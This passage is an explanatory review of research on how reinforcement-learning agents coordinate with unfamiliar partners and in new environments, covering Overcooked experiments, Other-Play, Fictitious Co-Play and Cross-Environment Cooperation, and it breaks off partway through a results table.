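# Learning to cooperate across environments: how AI agents carry coordination strategies into new tasks, and how this can be tested

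## What does it mean for cooperation to carry over, and why does it often fail?

Cooperative generalisation is the ability of an AI agent to work well with others in situations its training did not include. Two programs that have learned to run a simulated kitchen together may do so almost perfectly, yet either may be close to useless with a person, with a program from a separate run of the same training, or in a kitchen with the stove on the other wall. Researchers study the problem under several names, including zero-shot coordination, cross-environment cooperation and multi-agent meta-learning. A "meta-coordination strategy" is a method an agent can use in many environments to find a workable joint plan, as opposed to a plan fitted to one environment. The phrase is descriptive and not an established technical term.

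In this field, an agent is a program that observes its environment and acts on it. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

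The problem becomes harder when several agents learn at the same time, because each agent's environment includes the others, and every improvement in one policy changes the problem the rest are trying to solve. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts such problems by how the agents' rewards relate. In a shared-reward setting, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive setting, one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive setting, each agent has its own reward, and their interests partly agree and partly conflict. This last group includes social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Most work on unfamiliar partners uses shared rewards, which removes conflicts of interest, but it is still hard for an agent to fit its actions to its partner's.

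### New partners, new places, new rules

Cooperation can carry over in at least three senses, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. First, the partner may be new, as when an agent trained with one program has to work with another program or a person. Cooperating with a new partner without practising together first is called zero-shot coordination. Second, the layout or task may be new while the rules stay the same. In a kitchen task, for example, the pots and counters may be in different places. Third, the incentives or rules may be new, so that an action that used to be rewarded no longer is. When motives are mixed, a new partner can also change the incentives, since a stranger may not share the agent's goal at all. Du and colleagues note that an agent then has to cooperate with like-minded partners while resisting attempts to exploit it.

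Papers differ on what counts as a new environment. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), tasks share their rules and rewards and differ only in their starting state, such as where the stove is in a cooking game. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), tasks may also differ in what actions do and in what earns reward, so making soup might no longer earn anything. A claim that an agent "generalises to new environments" can therefore be much weaker than it sounds, because it may cover only changes in the starting state.

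### From a convention to a way of finding one

In a small game from Jha and colleagues, two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid that contains two green squares. Both earn 3 points for each step on which they stand on different green squares, and lose 1 point for every step. The simplest solution is a fixed convention in which the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down. This works perfectly with a partner that follows the same convention but fails with one that has settled on the reverse.

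An agent does better with a conditional rule such as "go to whichever square the partner is not heading for." This works with either kind of partner, provided that one of the two agents commits first. If both switch at the same moment, they can keep choosing the same square. But a conditional rule may still depend on the layout of one grid. For example, "up if the partner goes down" doesn't help when the squares are side by side.

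A "meta-coordination strategy" goes beyond a conditional rule because it is a procedure for finding a rule in an unfamiliar environment. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signalling game that calls for one. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four letters. Bob sees the letter and either guesses the number, for 1 point if right and minus 1 if wrong, or passes for 0. There are 16 rounds, and Bob learns the true number after each one. Pairs that train together settle on a private code, one of 24 possible one-to-one matches between numbers and letters. If Bob applies his old code to an unfamiliar Alice, he will on average read one letter in four correctly and finish at about minus 8. If he instead starts with no code, passes whenever a letter is new, and remembers its number for later rounds, he passes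 at most four times and scores at least 12, whichever code Alice uses.

### A score, and an average to aim at

Comparing such strategies requires a score. Jha and colleagues define S(partner, agent, environment) as the total reward that the pair can expect to collect when this agent plays with this partner in this environment. An agent whose cooperation carries over is one with a high average:

J(agent) = average of S(partner, agent, environment), with partners drawn from a distribution P and environments drawn from a distribution M.

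Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train agents on an objective of this joint form in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Older methods are special cases. J is the objective of population-based training when there is one environment and many partners, and of self-play across environments when there are many environments and the agent's only partner is a copy of itself. Ordinary self-play also pairs the agent with a copy of itself, but in a single environment.

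The formula leaves open what goes into P and M, and that choice largely determines what J measures. If M contains only rearranged kitchens, a high J is no evidence that the agent can cooperate under new rules. An average can also hide a partner with whom the agent fails completely, so the spread of the scores matters too. In mixed-motive tasks, a single number is not enough, because a policy can raise one agent's score by lowering another's.

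Meta-learning is one way to pursue a high average. Beck and colleagues explain it with the example of a robot chef. Training the robot from scratch in each customer's kitchen would take too long and might be dangerous, so its makers train it across many kitchens, at two levels. In the inner loop, the robot learns where the pots are in one kitchen and adjusts its behaviour. The outer loop runs across kitchens and changes how the robot adjusts, so that it needs less experience in the next one. Some applications allow practice episodes that don't count towards the score, but in zero-shot coordination the agent has to do any adapting while it is being scored. Beck and colleagues also note that the outer loop needs far more data than ordinary training, and that the resulting learner is fitted to its training tasks, which may make it worse at other kinds of task.

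In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) treat each task as a game that includes the agents' strategic interactions as well as their environment. They look for starting policies that all the agents can adapt to a new task with one or a few small corrections. They aim for a "meta-Nash equilibrium", in which no agent could improve its expected reward after adaptation by changing only its own starting policy. In simulated highway merging with nine vehicles, their method adapted faster than policies from conventional multi-agent training. However, all nine vehicles' starting policies came from the same training run, so the experiment tests adaptation to new tasks but provides little evidence about cooperation with unfamiliar agents.

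### Why practice with oneself misleads

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. It has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but competition is more forgiving than cooperation, as *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains. When one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who departs from best play can only help the agent, but when both sides share a reward, a partner who does something unexpected hurts them both. Jha and colleagues add that competition keeps producing varied strategies, since each player gains by finding weaknesses in the other's current strategy. Cooperating agents that have found one good arrangement have no incentive to look for another.

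Suppose two agents meet in a corridor, and each can keep left or keep right. They score 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Keeping left and keeping right are equally good ways to coordinate, but each works only if both partners use it. Such options are called conventions. Now suppose the same training program is run many times from different random starting points, known as seeds, and half the runs settle on left and half on right. Every agent scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself.

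Cross-play, by contrast, tests agents with partners they did not train with. Two agents from separate runs both keep left with probability ½ × ½ = ¼ and both keep right with probability ¼, so they collide in the other half of the pairings. Cross-play therefore averages ½, even though the agents in every run succeeded with their own training partners. With ten equally likely conventions, the average would be 1/10.

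*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to measure how far agents rely on habits that only their own training partners share. Researchers train several runs and record the score of every pairing in a square table. The average along the diagonal, where each run is paired with itself, is the self-play score. The average of the other entries is the inter-seed cross-play score. The measure is the self-play score minus the cross-play score, which is 1 − ½ = ½ in the corridor example.

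### Movements learned for one map

An agent can also fail when no convention is needed, because it has memorised what to do in the few situations that its own training produced. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates this problem with a toy game. One agent sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even shows which animal it was, regardless of the button pressed, so the second agent could always answer correctly. Self-play agents still failed with unfamiliar partners, because in training they had seen only the bulbs lit by the buttons their own partner usually pressed. An agent that trained with random button-pressing scored perfectly with every partner.

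The standard test bed is Overcooked, a much simplified version of a video game that Carroll and colleagues adapted to test coordination. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. There are five original kitchens. In Cramped Room the cooks easily bump into each other, in Forced Coordination neither can finish a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit passing onions over the counter works better than carrying them around. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen.

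The team informally observed both kinds of failure when people took the second cook's place. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks circulate around a central block, the problem was a convention. Self-play agents usually expected traffic to run in only one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The failure in Cramped Room didn't depend on any agreement between the cooks. An agent with a finished soup always stepped right and then down to deliver it, even when a person was in the way and another short route was free.

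Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar situations. In each kitchen, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more whose practice episodes began from situations that had come up in games between different agents. The second group also practised only with copies of themselves, so they could not settle on a convention with one another.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play with varied starting situations |
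|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In Counter Circuit, where the average score was 59, some pairs did as well as in self-play and others delivered nothing. Training from varied starting situations eliminated these complete failures. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether an agent can handle unfamiliar situations and is a poor test of coordination. The Forced Coordination results strongly support this conclusion, since the gap between self-play and play with other agents almost disappears. The support is weaker in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where agents trained from varied starting situations still scored 71 and 44 points less with each other than in self-play. The experiment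 also tested every agent only in the kitchen it had trained in.

### Other-Play: removing arbitrary conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to stop self-play from producing arbitrary conventions. It illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers, without talking, and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 when paired with its copy. But players have no way to tell the nine apart, so strangers who choose among them match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Strangers do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

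Other-Play turns this reasoning into a training objective. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves a game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that give the same reward. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward when the two players use policies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play instead maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the symmetries φ, which amounts to practising with a partner whose labels change at random from game to game. A convention that depends on an arbitrary label then fails in training much as it would with a stranger, so the agent learns something else. This helps only if the game has another way to coordinate. The corridor has none, because left and right are mirror images and the players make a single simultaneous choice, so Other-Play would also average ½ there.

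The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to tell each other what they hold. The relevant symmetry is that the colours are interchangeable. Agents from a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play. With Other-Play, the cross-play score rose to 15.32. An unrelated addition, which made the agents predict whether a card was playable, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without Other-Play and to 22.07 with it, so Other-Play accounts for only part of the best result. In a small but fairly clear test, twenty people from a board-game club averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

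Other-Play needs someone to supply the symmetries. Finding them is computationally hard (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022, *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*), and in Overcooked they differ from one kitchen to the next. If the list is incomplete, agents can still learn private signals that the listed symmetries don't rule out. One of the Hanabi agents, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which means the same thing however the colours are swapped.

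The method also assumes that the partner's designers have agreed to use it, but if they have, it seems to tolerate differences in programming. Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and kept the eleven that played competently. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same version. The result covers only one game and one underlying learning algorithm.

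### Fictitious Co-Play: practising with many partners

A different approach leaves conventions in place and exposes the agent to many of them. In the version of population-based training that Carroll and colleagues tried, a group of agents learns by playing each other, and altered copies of the best agents regularly replace the weakest. These agents had much the same trouble playing with people as self-play agents did. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) suggest that this is because agents that learn together under a shared reward come to play alike, so the group is less varied than one would expect from its size.

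Their alternative, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. First they train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each can develop its own conventions, and save every agent at three points: before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. Then they train a new agent with partners from this pool. The partners' policies stay frozen, so only the new agent adapts.

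Including unskilled partners in the training pool was important. In Overcooked, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per episode when paired with a program that imitated human players, compared with 4.7 when the pool had only fully trained partners. In an online study with 114 people, teams that included a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with any of the rival agents, one of which had trained with a model of human play. The participants also preferred it as a partner. The agent had never played with these people before, but it had trained in the same kitchens.

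Fictitious Co-Play relies on its pool of training partners resembling the strangers the agent will meet. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool, and that their method requires a known and fixed reward. Ni and colleagues argue that a single agent trained on a large pool may learn behaviour that works tolerably with every partner without adapting to any of them. This happened in their game of numbers and letters as the pool grew, and a method that chose among several specialised policies performed better.

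Both remedies struggle in OvercookedV2, the harder version of the game that Gessler and colleagues designed. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and one may be able to see the recipe while the other cannot. In a small layout where the cooks must work out signals during play, Other-Play agents scored 121 with themselves and minus 3 in cross-play (serving a wrong dish loses points). Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 35 with themselves and 6 in cross-play, though they trained with a pool of partners that Gessler and colleagues acknowledge was relatively small. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher cross-play scores on this benchmark from policies that large language models wrote as computer code.

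Training with varied partners also doesn't prepare an agent for an unfamiliar map. In the game of the green squares, Jha and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play agents coped better than self-play agents with a new partner on the grid they had trained on, but failed once the squares and starting positions moved. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in Overcooked. They trained self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and three later methods separately on each of the original kitchens, then tested the agents in 100 new computer-generated kitchens. All five methods failed, although the rules and reward were the same and only the positions of the walls, pots and dispensers differed.

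## Does practice in many environments make an agent a better partner?

An obvious remedy for an agent that fails in a rearranged kitchen is to train it in many kitchens. Jha and colleagues did this and found something less obvious. Their agents also became better at working with unfamiliar partners, although each had practised only with a copy of itself. They call the method Cross-Environment Cooperation. Its objective, in the notation of the previous section, is:

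J(agent) = average of S(agent, agent, environment), with environments drawn from a distribution M.

The agent appears twice because it plays both parts. Fictitious Co-Play needs a new pool of partners for each new kitchen, while Cross-Environment Cooperation trains one policy for all the kitchens.

Training on many maps can prepare an agent for new partners for two reasons. First, a convention fitted to a single map stops working when the map changes. An agent that has to score well on thousands of maps needs a rule about the squares and its partner's position, and separate training runs are more likely to arrive at the same rule when the task itself suggests it. Second, an agent that has started from many different positions is less likely to falter when a new partner does something unexpected. Gessler and colleagues showed that varying the starting situations within one kitchen closed much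 of the gap between self-play and cross-play, so this wider experience can help considerably even when the map stays the same.

Neither reason rules out conventions altogether. "Red takes the leftmost square" is as arbitrary as "red goes up", but it works on almost every map.

### The Dual Destination game

Jha and colleagues first tried the method on the game of the green squares, which they call Dual Destination. In the original version, the grid is five by five and both squares are equally far from both agents. Each step in the right place earns a reward of 3 minus a penalty of 1, for a net of 2 points. The score over 100 steps therefore can't exceed 200, and dividing by 200 puts every score on a common scale.

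No pair can actually reach 200, because the agents have to walk to the squares. Jha and colleagues worked out the score of an oracle, meaning an agent that responds perfectly to whichever square its partner chooses. It spends three steps walking, at a cost of 3 points, and then earns 2 points on each of the remaining 97:

(97 × 2 − 3) / 200 = 191 / 200 = 0.955

To train their own agents, they set the squares and starting positions at random in every episode, excluding the original arrangement. On the original grid, pairs of these agents from separate training runs averaged 0.931, about 2.5% below the oracle, and clearly beat both self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained on that grid. On new arrangements they averaged 0.966, higher than the oracle's score on the original grid, presumably because random placement often starts the agents closer to the squares. The training took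 no more computation than ordinary self-play on one grid.

An agent trained from random positions may do well with a stranger, despite never having met one, because it has already seen positions like those the stranger creates. At the start, the two ways of dividing the squares are equally good. Once the partner takes a step up, it is nearer to the upper square, so the division that gives it that square is shorter. A self-play agent whose copy always went down has never seen this position, but an agent trained from random positions has seen many like it. In most of them, the sensible choice was the square that its partner was further from. This explanation is plausible, but Jha and colleagues did not test it directly.

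A harder version of the game suggests a limit to the method. It adds a pair of pink squares to the green pair, and the agents can earn the reward on either pair, so they have four ways to succeed instead of two. Agents trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation averaged 0.404 with unfamiliar partners on the original grid and 0.446 on new ones. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play averaged 0.251 on the grid they had trained on and 0.005 on others. The 0.404 is less than half of 0.931, though Jha and colleagues call the fall slight. Agents can use distance to decide who takes which green square, but it may not help them choose between green and pink. If agents from some training runs come to favour green and agents from others favour pink, they will clash. Slower learning on a harder task could also account for part of the fall, but Zhang and colleagues later confirmed in a similar game that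 agents trained this way still form conventions.

The agents also needed memory. Jha and colleagues gave them a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so an agent can adjust to what has happened in the episode. Without it, agents in Dual Destination never achieved a positive score, even in training. This fits the idea of meta-learning, but it is weak evidence that memory helps agents cooperate with strangers, because the agents without memory could not even cooperate with their own copies.

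### A supply of kitchens

In Overcooked, training on random layouts is harder to arrange, because a badly placed pot can make soup impossible. The generator that Jha and colleagues wrote keeps the walls of one of the five classic kitchens and removes everything else. It puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point on sections of wall that a cook can reach, then adds a second set on any wall that is still free. In kitchens with one connected floor, the cooks can start anywhere. Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination have a divider down the middle, so the generator starts one cook in each half. Otherwise both cooks might be stuck on the side without the equipment.

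Finally, the generator rotates about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and adds wall around the edges to make a nine-by-nine grid. It discards a kitchen and starts again if the equipment is in the same places as in a kitchen reserved for testing. The procedure can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens.

Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, which takes at least five hours on one graphics processor, where the software runs at up to 10 million steps a minute. Jha and colleagues gave the same number of steps to three methods that train in a single kitchen: ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training). E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random, so that the agent cannot rely on it too closely, and a second network learns to predict the partner's next action. Jha and colleagues regarded E3T as the best existing method for cooperating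 with unfamiliar partners in one kitchen.

The researchers ran each method six times and paired agents from different runs. In the five classic kitchens, the single-kitchen methods had a considerable advantage because they had trained a separate agent in each one, while the generated training kitchens excluded all five. Cross-Environment Cooperation still scored higher than all three single-kitchen methods, averaging 130.5 points, or about six and a half soups. The second test used 100 more kitchens from the generator that no agent had seen. The agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero in every one, and the agents trained across kitchens did far better.

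A good cross-play score can mislead if every run settles on the same habit. Six agents that all walk clockwise will coordinate well with each other but may do badly with any other partner. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different methods. They treated the resulting scores as payoffs in a larger game, in which each player chooses a training method and methods that do well become more common. In both sets of kitchens, the population moved towards Cross-Environment Cooperation or a fine-tuned version of it.

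In Counter Circuit, the cooks can move in either direction around a central counter. One self-play agent had learned to go clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled to work together. An agent trained across many kitchens could work with both. It moved around more evenly and spent most of its time near the pots, ingredients and serving point, whereas the self-play agents kept to a fixed route and seemed to use at most one pot.

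Jha and colleagues conclude that training in varied kitchens teaches agents general norms of cooperation, but broader coverage of situations during training could explain much of the same evidence. Their kitchens differ only in the starting state of an episode, so the method is formally self-play from varied starting states, which Gessler and colleagues also used within one kitchen. Comparing the two methods after equal training would show how much the new kitchens add, but Jha and colleagues did not make that comparison.

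### Why people preferred a lower-scoring partner

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people online, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, which they considered the two hardest of the classic kitchens. Each person played 200-step rounds with agents from the different methods, in random order, and answered seven questions after each round. The agents trained across many kitchens had never seen either of these two. They scored higher with people than the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained there, but lower than the E3T agents.

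On average across the seven questions, however, people rated the agents trained across many kitchens above E3T, both with and without fine-tuning. Jha and colleagues report that this advantage was statistically significant for the fine-tuned agents. People rated the agents without fine-tuning highest for adapting to what they did, for consistency, for coordination and for being enjoyable to work with, and found them the least frustrating.

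A partial explanation is that the agents trained across many kitchens collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues noticed that these agents moved out of a person's way even when this delayed a delivery. They also suggest that an agent that adapts to its partner will score less when the partner has a poor plan, while E3T may adapt less in order to score more. This would explain both findings, because a person who wants to carry onions the long way round can do so without the agent getting in the way, but the pair delivers fewer soups.

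An agent can also avoid collisions by doing very little, but an idle agent would not have outscored Fictitious Co-Play. The study did not vary collisions separately, so it is unclear whether they caused the ratings. The answers to the seven questions rose and fell together closely (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such agreement with a maximum of 1, was about 0.87), so they are not independent confirmations and may largely reflect one overall impression of each partner. All the participants spoke fluent English, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that people from other cultures might play differently and judge the agents differently.

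The result is still useful to anyone designing an assistant. The Overcooked score counts soups and does not account for whether the person had to keep stepping aside. Jha and colleagues note that a high score can hide frustrating behaviour, such as forcing the person to adapt to the agent or finishing the task without really cooperating.

### Generality and specialisation

Extra practice in one kitchen may make a broadly trained agent a better partner there but a worse one elsewhere. Jha and colleagues made five copies of a trained agent and gave each another 100 million steps of self-play in one classic kitchen, a thirtieth of the original training. The extra training raised cross-play scores in those kitchens well above the original agent's, but lowered them in the 100 new kitchens, where the fine-tuned agents averaged 41.7 points, or about two soups.

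McKee, Leibo and colleagues found the same tension several years earlier in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021). They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 computer-generated levels of four games and tested them on 100 held-out levels. The games were a version of Overcooked; a traffic game in which eight players have to avoid collisions; two-against-two Capture the Flag; and HarvestPatch, in which six players collect apples that grow back only if some are left nearby.

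In all four games, agents that had trained on more levels did better on new ones. The difference between scores on training levels and on new levels almost disappeared at around 1,000 training levels. In Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues compared teams using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On new levels, the rating rose from 258 for agents trained on one level to 1,369 for those trained on 10,000. But training on more levels sometimes made agents worse on familiar ones. On a Capture the Flag level that all the agents had trained on, the rating peaked at 1,245 with 100 training levels and fell to 1,124 with 10,000. In Overcooked, scores on a familiar level were also highest with 100 or 1,000 training levels.

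McKee and colleagues also paired agents that had different amounts of training. On new Overcooked levels, an agent did better if it had trained on many levels, and better still if its partner had too. This supports the later claim about partners, though the study had no human players.

HarvestPatch is a social dilemma in which picking apples greedily raises a player's own reward in the short term. The highest individual rewards went to agents trained on one level that joined a group trained on 10,000. The lowest went to agents trained on many levels that joined a group trained on one. This may be because agents trained on many levels left more apples for others, but the rewards alone cannot establish this. In a game of this kind, an agent can be a better partner without earning more reward itself.

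In a second set of experiments, McKee and colleagues varied the partners instead, training agents on a single level in groups of one to eight (up to sixteen in Capture the Flag). They measured a group's variety by estimating how often two of its agents would choose different actions in the same situation. Larger groups were more varied in every game. Agents from larger groups did better in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, but group size made no detectable difference in the traffic game or HarvestPatch. Partner diversity therefore improved performance less reliably than environment diversity, at least in groups of this size, although McKee and colleagues, unlike Jha and colleagues later, did not compare the two using equal computation.

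### When automatic curricula fail

The training environments discussed so far came from a random generator. An alternative is unsupervised environment design, in which a program chooses or builds environments to suit what the agent can currently do. Most such programs aim for high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in an environment and the score the agent gets. Regret is low in easy environments, because the agent already does nearly as well as possible, and zero in impossible ones, because even the best possible score is zero. In principle, maximising regret therefore leads to environments that the agent could solve but doesn't yet.

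*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works for cooperation. Its agents trained for about 400 million steps in generated kitchens with up to 15 walls and one or two of each piece of equipment. They then played in the five classic kitchens, none of which they had trained in. The table gives the average self-play scores for the best of three network designs.

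| Source of the training kitchens | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random generation | 4.2 |
| Random generation, with replay of kitchens that seem to have high regret (PLR) | 0.7 |
| The same, with small edits to stored kitchens (ACCEL) | 0.6 |
| A teacher program that learns to design kitchens (PAIRED) | 13.1 |
| The five test kitchens themselves | 216.8 |

Each soup delivered was worth 20 points, and even the best curriculum produced less than one delivery per episode on average. These agents were playing with copies of themselves, so most of them failed even with a familiar partner. With unfamiliar partners, the PAIRED agents often did little better than an agent that acted at random. In Cramped Room, they averaged 72 points with a pool of Fictitious Co-Play partners, while the random agent averaged 66 with the same pool.

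Jha and colleagues suggest that unsolvable kitchens explain the difference between this result and the success of Cross-Environment Cooperation. Their generator guarantees that soup can be made in every kitchen. Ruhdorfer and colleagues left that to the curriculum, and found that about a quarter of their randomly generated kitchens were unsolvable. The wasted practice must have done some harm, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The agents still had around 300 million steps of practice in solvable kitchens, and they scored only 4.2.

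Another experiment helps to test the explanation, although it had a different purpose. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) generated 6,000 kitchens and used a path-finding program to check that the cooks could reach all the equipment. In cross-play on five new kitchens, two curricula based on regret still did worse than random sampling, while a curriculum that favoured kitchens and partners with which the agent scored badly did better. In a small study with 20 people, that curriculum also beat the other methods in four of the five kitchens, all but the hardest.

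So removing impossible kitchens did not fix the regret-based curricula. Part of the problem seems to be how they estimate regret. Nobody knows the best possible score in a new kitchen, so the programs that You and colleagues tested look for kitchens where the agent does better than it predicted. A pair that never delivers anything doesn't beat the prediction, whether the kitchen is impossible or just hard, so the curriculum is unlikely to return to that kitchen. Consistent with this, You and colleagues observed that one of the two curricula filled its store of practice kitchens with easy ones as training went on. Selecting kitchens by low scores instead of regret improved the other curriculum's results in all five test kitchens when the partner was a program that imitates people. You and colleagues warn, however, that favouring low scores can select kitchens that are too hard to learn anything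 from.

None of this explains why random generation worked so well for Jha and colleagues and so badly for Ruhdorfer and colleagues. Jha and colleagues trained their agents for 3 billion steps, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues for 400 million. But the PAIRED agents had stopped improving in their training kitchens and still did poorly in the test kitchens, so more of the same practice might not have helped them much.

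Ruhdorfer and colleagues instead favour the explanation that Jha and colleagues trained on variations of the test kitchens. The description of the generator supports this. All the training kitchens and all 100 "new" kitchens have the walls of one of the five classic kitchens. Only the equipment, the starting positions and sometimes the orientation change. To see how much this matters, Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained agents with Cross-Environment Cooperation and tested them in 32 other kitchens, many of them mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of simple rooms. These agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 episodes. PAIRED agents averaged 19.9 points in the same kitchens.

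Ruhdorfer and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and a score so close to zero might partly reflect a technical mismatch between the two sets of kitchens. It is still the most direct evidence available on the disagreement, and it favours their explanation over the one about impossible kitchens. An experiment could settle the matter by keeping the agents and the amount of training the same and changing the solvability check and the source of the walls one at a time, but neither team has run one.

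### New layouts under the same rules

The kitchens are a limited test because they have similar walls and because the recipe, the effect of each action and the shared reward are the same in all of them. A "new environment" here therefore means a new layout. McKee, Ruhdorfer, You and their colleagues also kept the rules of each game constant across levels.

An agent can therefore succeed by learning once how to make soup and keep out of the other cook's way, then applying both skills wherever the pots are. That is more than the single-kitchen agents managed. But this does not test whether two agents could work out an unfamiliar recipe together, or notice that serving soup no longer brought a reward. The agents also learned to give way, which people liked, in a setting where doing so was safe, because a cook who steps aside still gets the full reward when the other one delivers. If each cook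 were rewarded separately, a partner could take advantage of this habit.

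## Is it better to vary partners and environments together?

An agent that trains across many kitchens with copies of itself sees only one style of play, while Fictitious Co-Play provides many partners but only one kitchen. In an early attempt to vary both, Jha and colleagues trained agents across generated kitchens using E3T, with the partner's randomness set to one half. These agents did poorly in the five classic kitchens, averaging 28.2 points in cross-play, compared with 130.5 for agents that had practised with ordinary copies of themselves. They did better in the 100 new kitchens, averaging 58.1 compared with the fine-tuned agents' 41.7.

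Jha and colleagues suggest that combining erratic partners with constantly changing kitchens made learning too noisy, so the agents needed larger networks and longer training. Another possible reason is that random behavior is less useful for learning than real variety. An agent can learn to go clockwise from a partner that walks clockwise, but it can learn little from a partner that keeps making random moves.

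### Varied partners in varied kitchens

Zhang and colleagues used competent partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, has two stages. In the first, several agents train separately, each with copies of itself, across the kitchens that Jha and colleagues' generator produces. As in Fictitious Co-Play, Zhang and colleagues save each agent at three points, in this case early, midway and late in training. Six agents saved three times give 18 partners, and two more agents are held out for testing.

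In the second stage, a new agent trains with this frozen population, again across generated kitchens. Its objective is J, the joint average from the first section, taken over these partners and kitchens.

The order of the stages matters because a partner trained in one kitchen would be useless in the next. A fully trained partner from the first stage can cook in most kitchens the generator produces, so the same population can be used for all of them. This method needs more computation, since training six partners and one new agent for 3 billion steps each takes about seven times as many steps as training a single self-play agent.

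This works only if the partners differ from one another, and Zhang and colleagues found that training across kitchens had not made them all alike. In Coordination Ring, some partners holding an onion in the bottom left corner tended to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others tended to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one. Within any one kitchen, though, the partners were not unusually varied. On a measure of how much their choices differed in the same situation, where 0 means that they all behave identically, the population scored 0.30. That is about the same as a Fictitious Co-Play population (0.31) and well below one from CoMeDi (0.43), a method designed to produce varied partners.

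### Predicting the next state

The new agent also has a second task, which is to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. A recurrent network compresses everything the agent has observed in the episode into a list of numbers, called the latent state and written z. The agent chooses its action from z. A separate part of the network takes z and the chosen action and predicts the next state, and training reduces the loss

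L = average of −log p(next state | z, own action).

The full objective is J − λL, where λ sets how much the prediction counts.

This encourages the agent to model its partner because the kitchen's rules involve no chance and the agent's own action is already an input, so once the agent has learned the rules, only the partner's action is left to predict. Suppose the partner is carrying an onion past a pot, and half of the partners in the population would drop it in while the other half would walk on. An agent that cannot tell which kind of partner it has can do no better than give each outcome a probability of ½, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the partner's earlier behaviour reveals which kind it is, and z keeps that information, the loss can fall almost to 0. But the loss only rewards predicting what the partner will do next, which may not require knowing its goal.

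When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores clearly fell. They do not report results for adding prediction to an agent that trains across kitchens with copies of itself, so it is hard to tell how much of the method's advantage comes from varied partners and how much from prediction.

### A two-by-two test

The clearest comparison uses a foraging game on a small grid with two goals, A and B. The two agents earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. Zhang and colleagues kept some goal positions and some partners out of training, then tested four methods on every combination of familiar and new goal positions and partners.

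| | Familiar goal positions | New goal positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar partner** | All four methods do well | Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play fail; both cross-environment methods do well |
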